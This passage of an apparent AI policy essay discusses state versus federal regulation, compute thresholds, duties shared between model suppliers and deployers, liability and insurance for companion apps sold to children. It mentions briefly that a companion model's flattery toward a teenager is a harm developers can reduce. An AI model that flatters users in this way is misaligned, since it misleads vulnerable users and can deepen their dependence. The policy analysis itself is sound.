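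Congress could do more damage to state rules, but Jenner & Block noted in 2026 that its attempts to override state laws had failed so far. The three main frontier bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. States can also rely on general consumer law, as the eight that sued OpenAI did, because a federal statute aimed at state AI laws might not affect those older statutes. Regulating models instead of deployment would not make state laws uniform. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that two states with the same compute threshold could count training compute differently, so that one covers a model and the other doesn't.

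### Combining the tools

Narayanan and Kapoor mention the least cost avoider principle, which places a duty on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. With AI products, the duty often falls on several parties, because each controls something different. For the teenager's companion app, the developer can reduce flattery in the model, the start-up can turn off memory at night, and the app store can reject an app that has no crisis protocol. Asking any one of them to do all three would cost more and work less well.

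A compute threshold can still serve as a first screen. Frazier and Reddie accept it as a trigger for closer scrutiny, and Ansari as a way to pick out models that may be highly capable. It is most useful for dangers that appear first in the largest models. But a developer that plans to release a model's weights should first test the model's persuasiveness and behaviour, whatever the model's size, because the weights cannot be recalled once they are public.

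The duties of suppliers and deployers also need to be connected. Connecticut exempts most companies that only supply a model, which leaves a start-up that deploys the model answerable for something it can't examine. A state could exempt a supplier only if it gives deployers the results of its behaviour tests and warns them before each update. Goemans and colleagues similarly suggest that developers give system providers detailed documentation of their tests. Deployers could in turn report serious incidents to the developer. That would provide some of the continuous, real-world evaluation advocated in a Fortune article (2026), which argues that nobody can certify a system in advance for every tool and context.

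Shared duties make it easier for each company to blame another, as the confusion over which companies supplied the AI toys showed. An injured family should be able to claim against the company that sold the product. The seller could then recover some of the money from the developer if the developer published wrong results or changed the model without warning. A start-up that sold the product may have run out of money by then, so a state might also require companies that sell companions to children to carry insurance.
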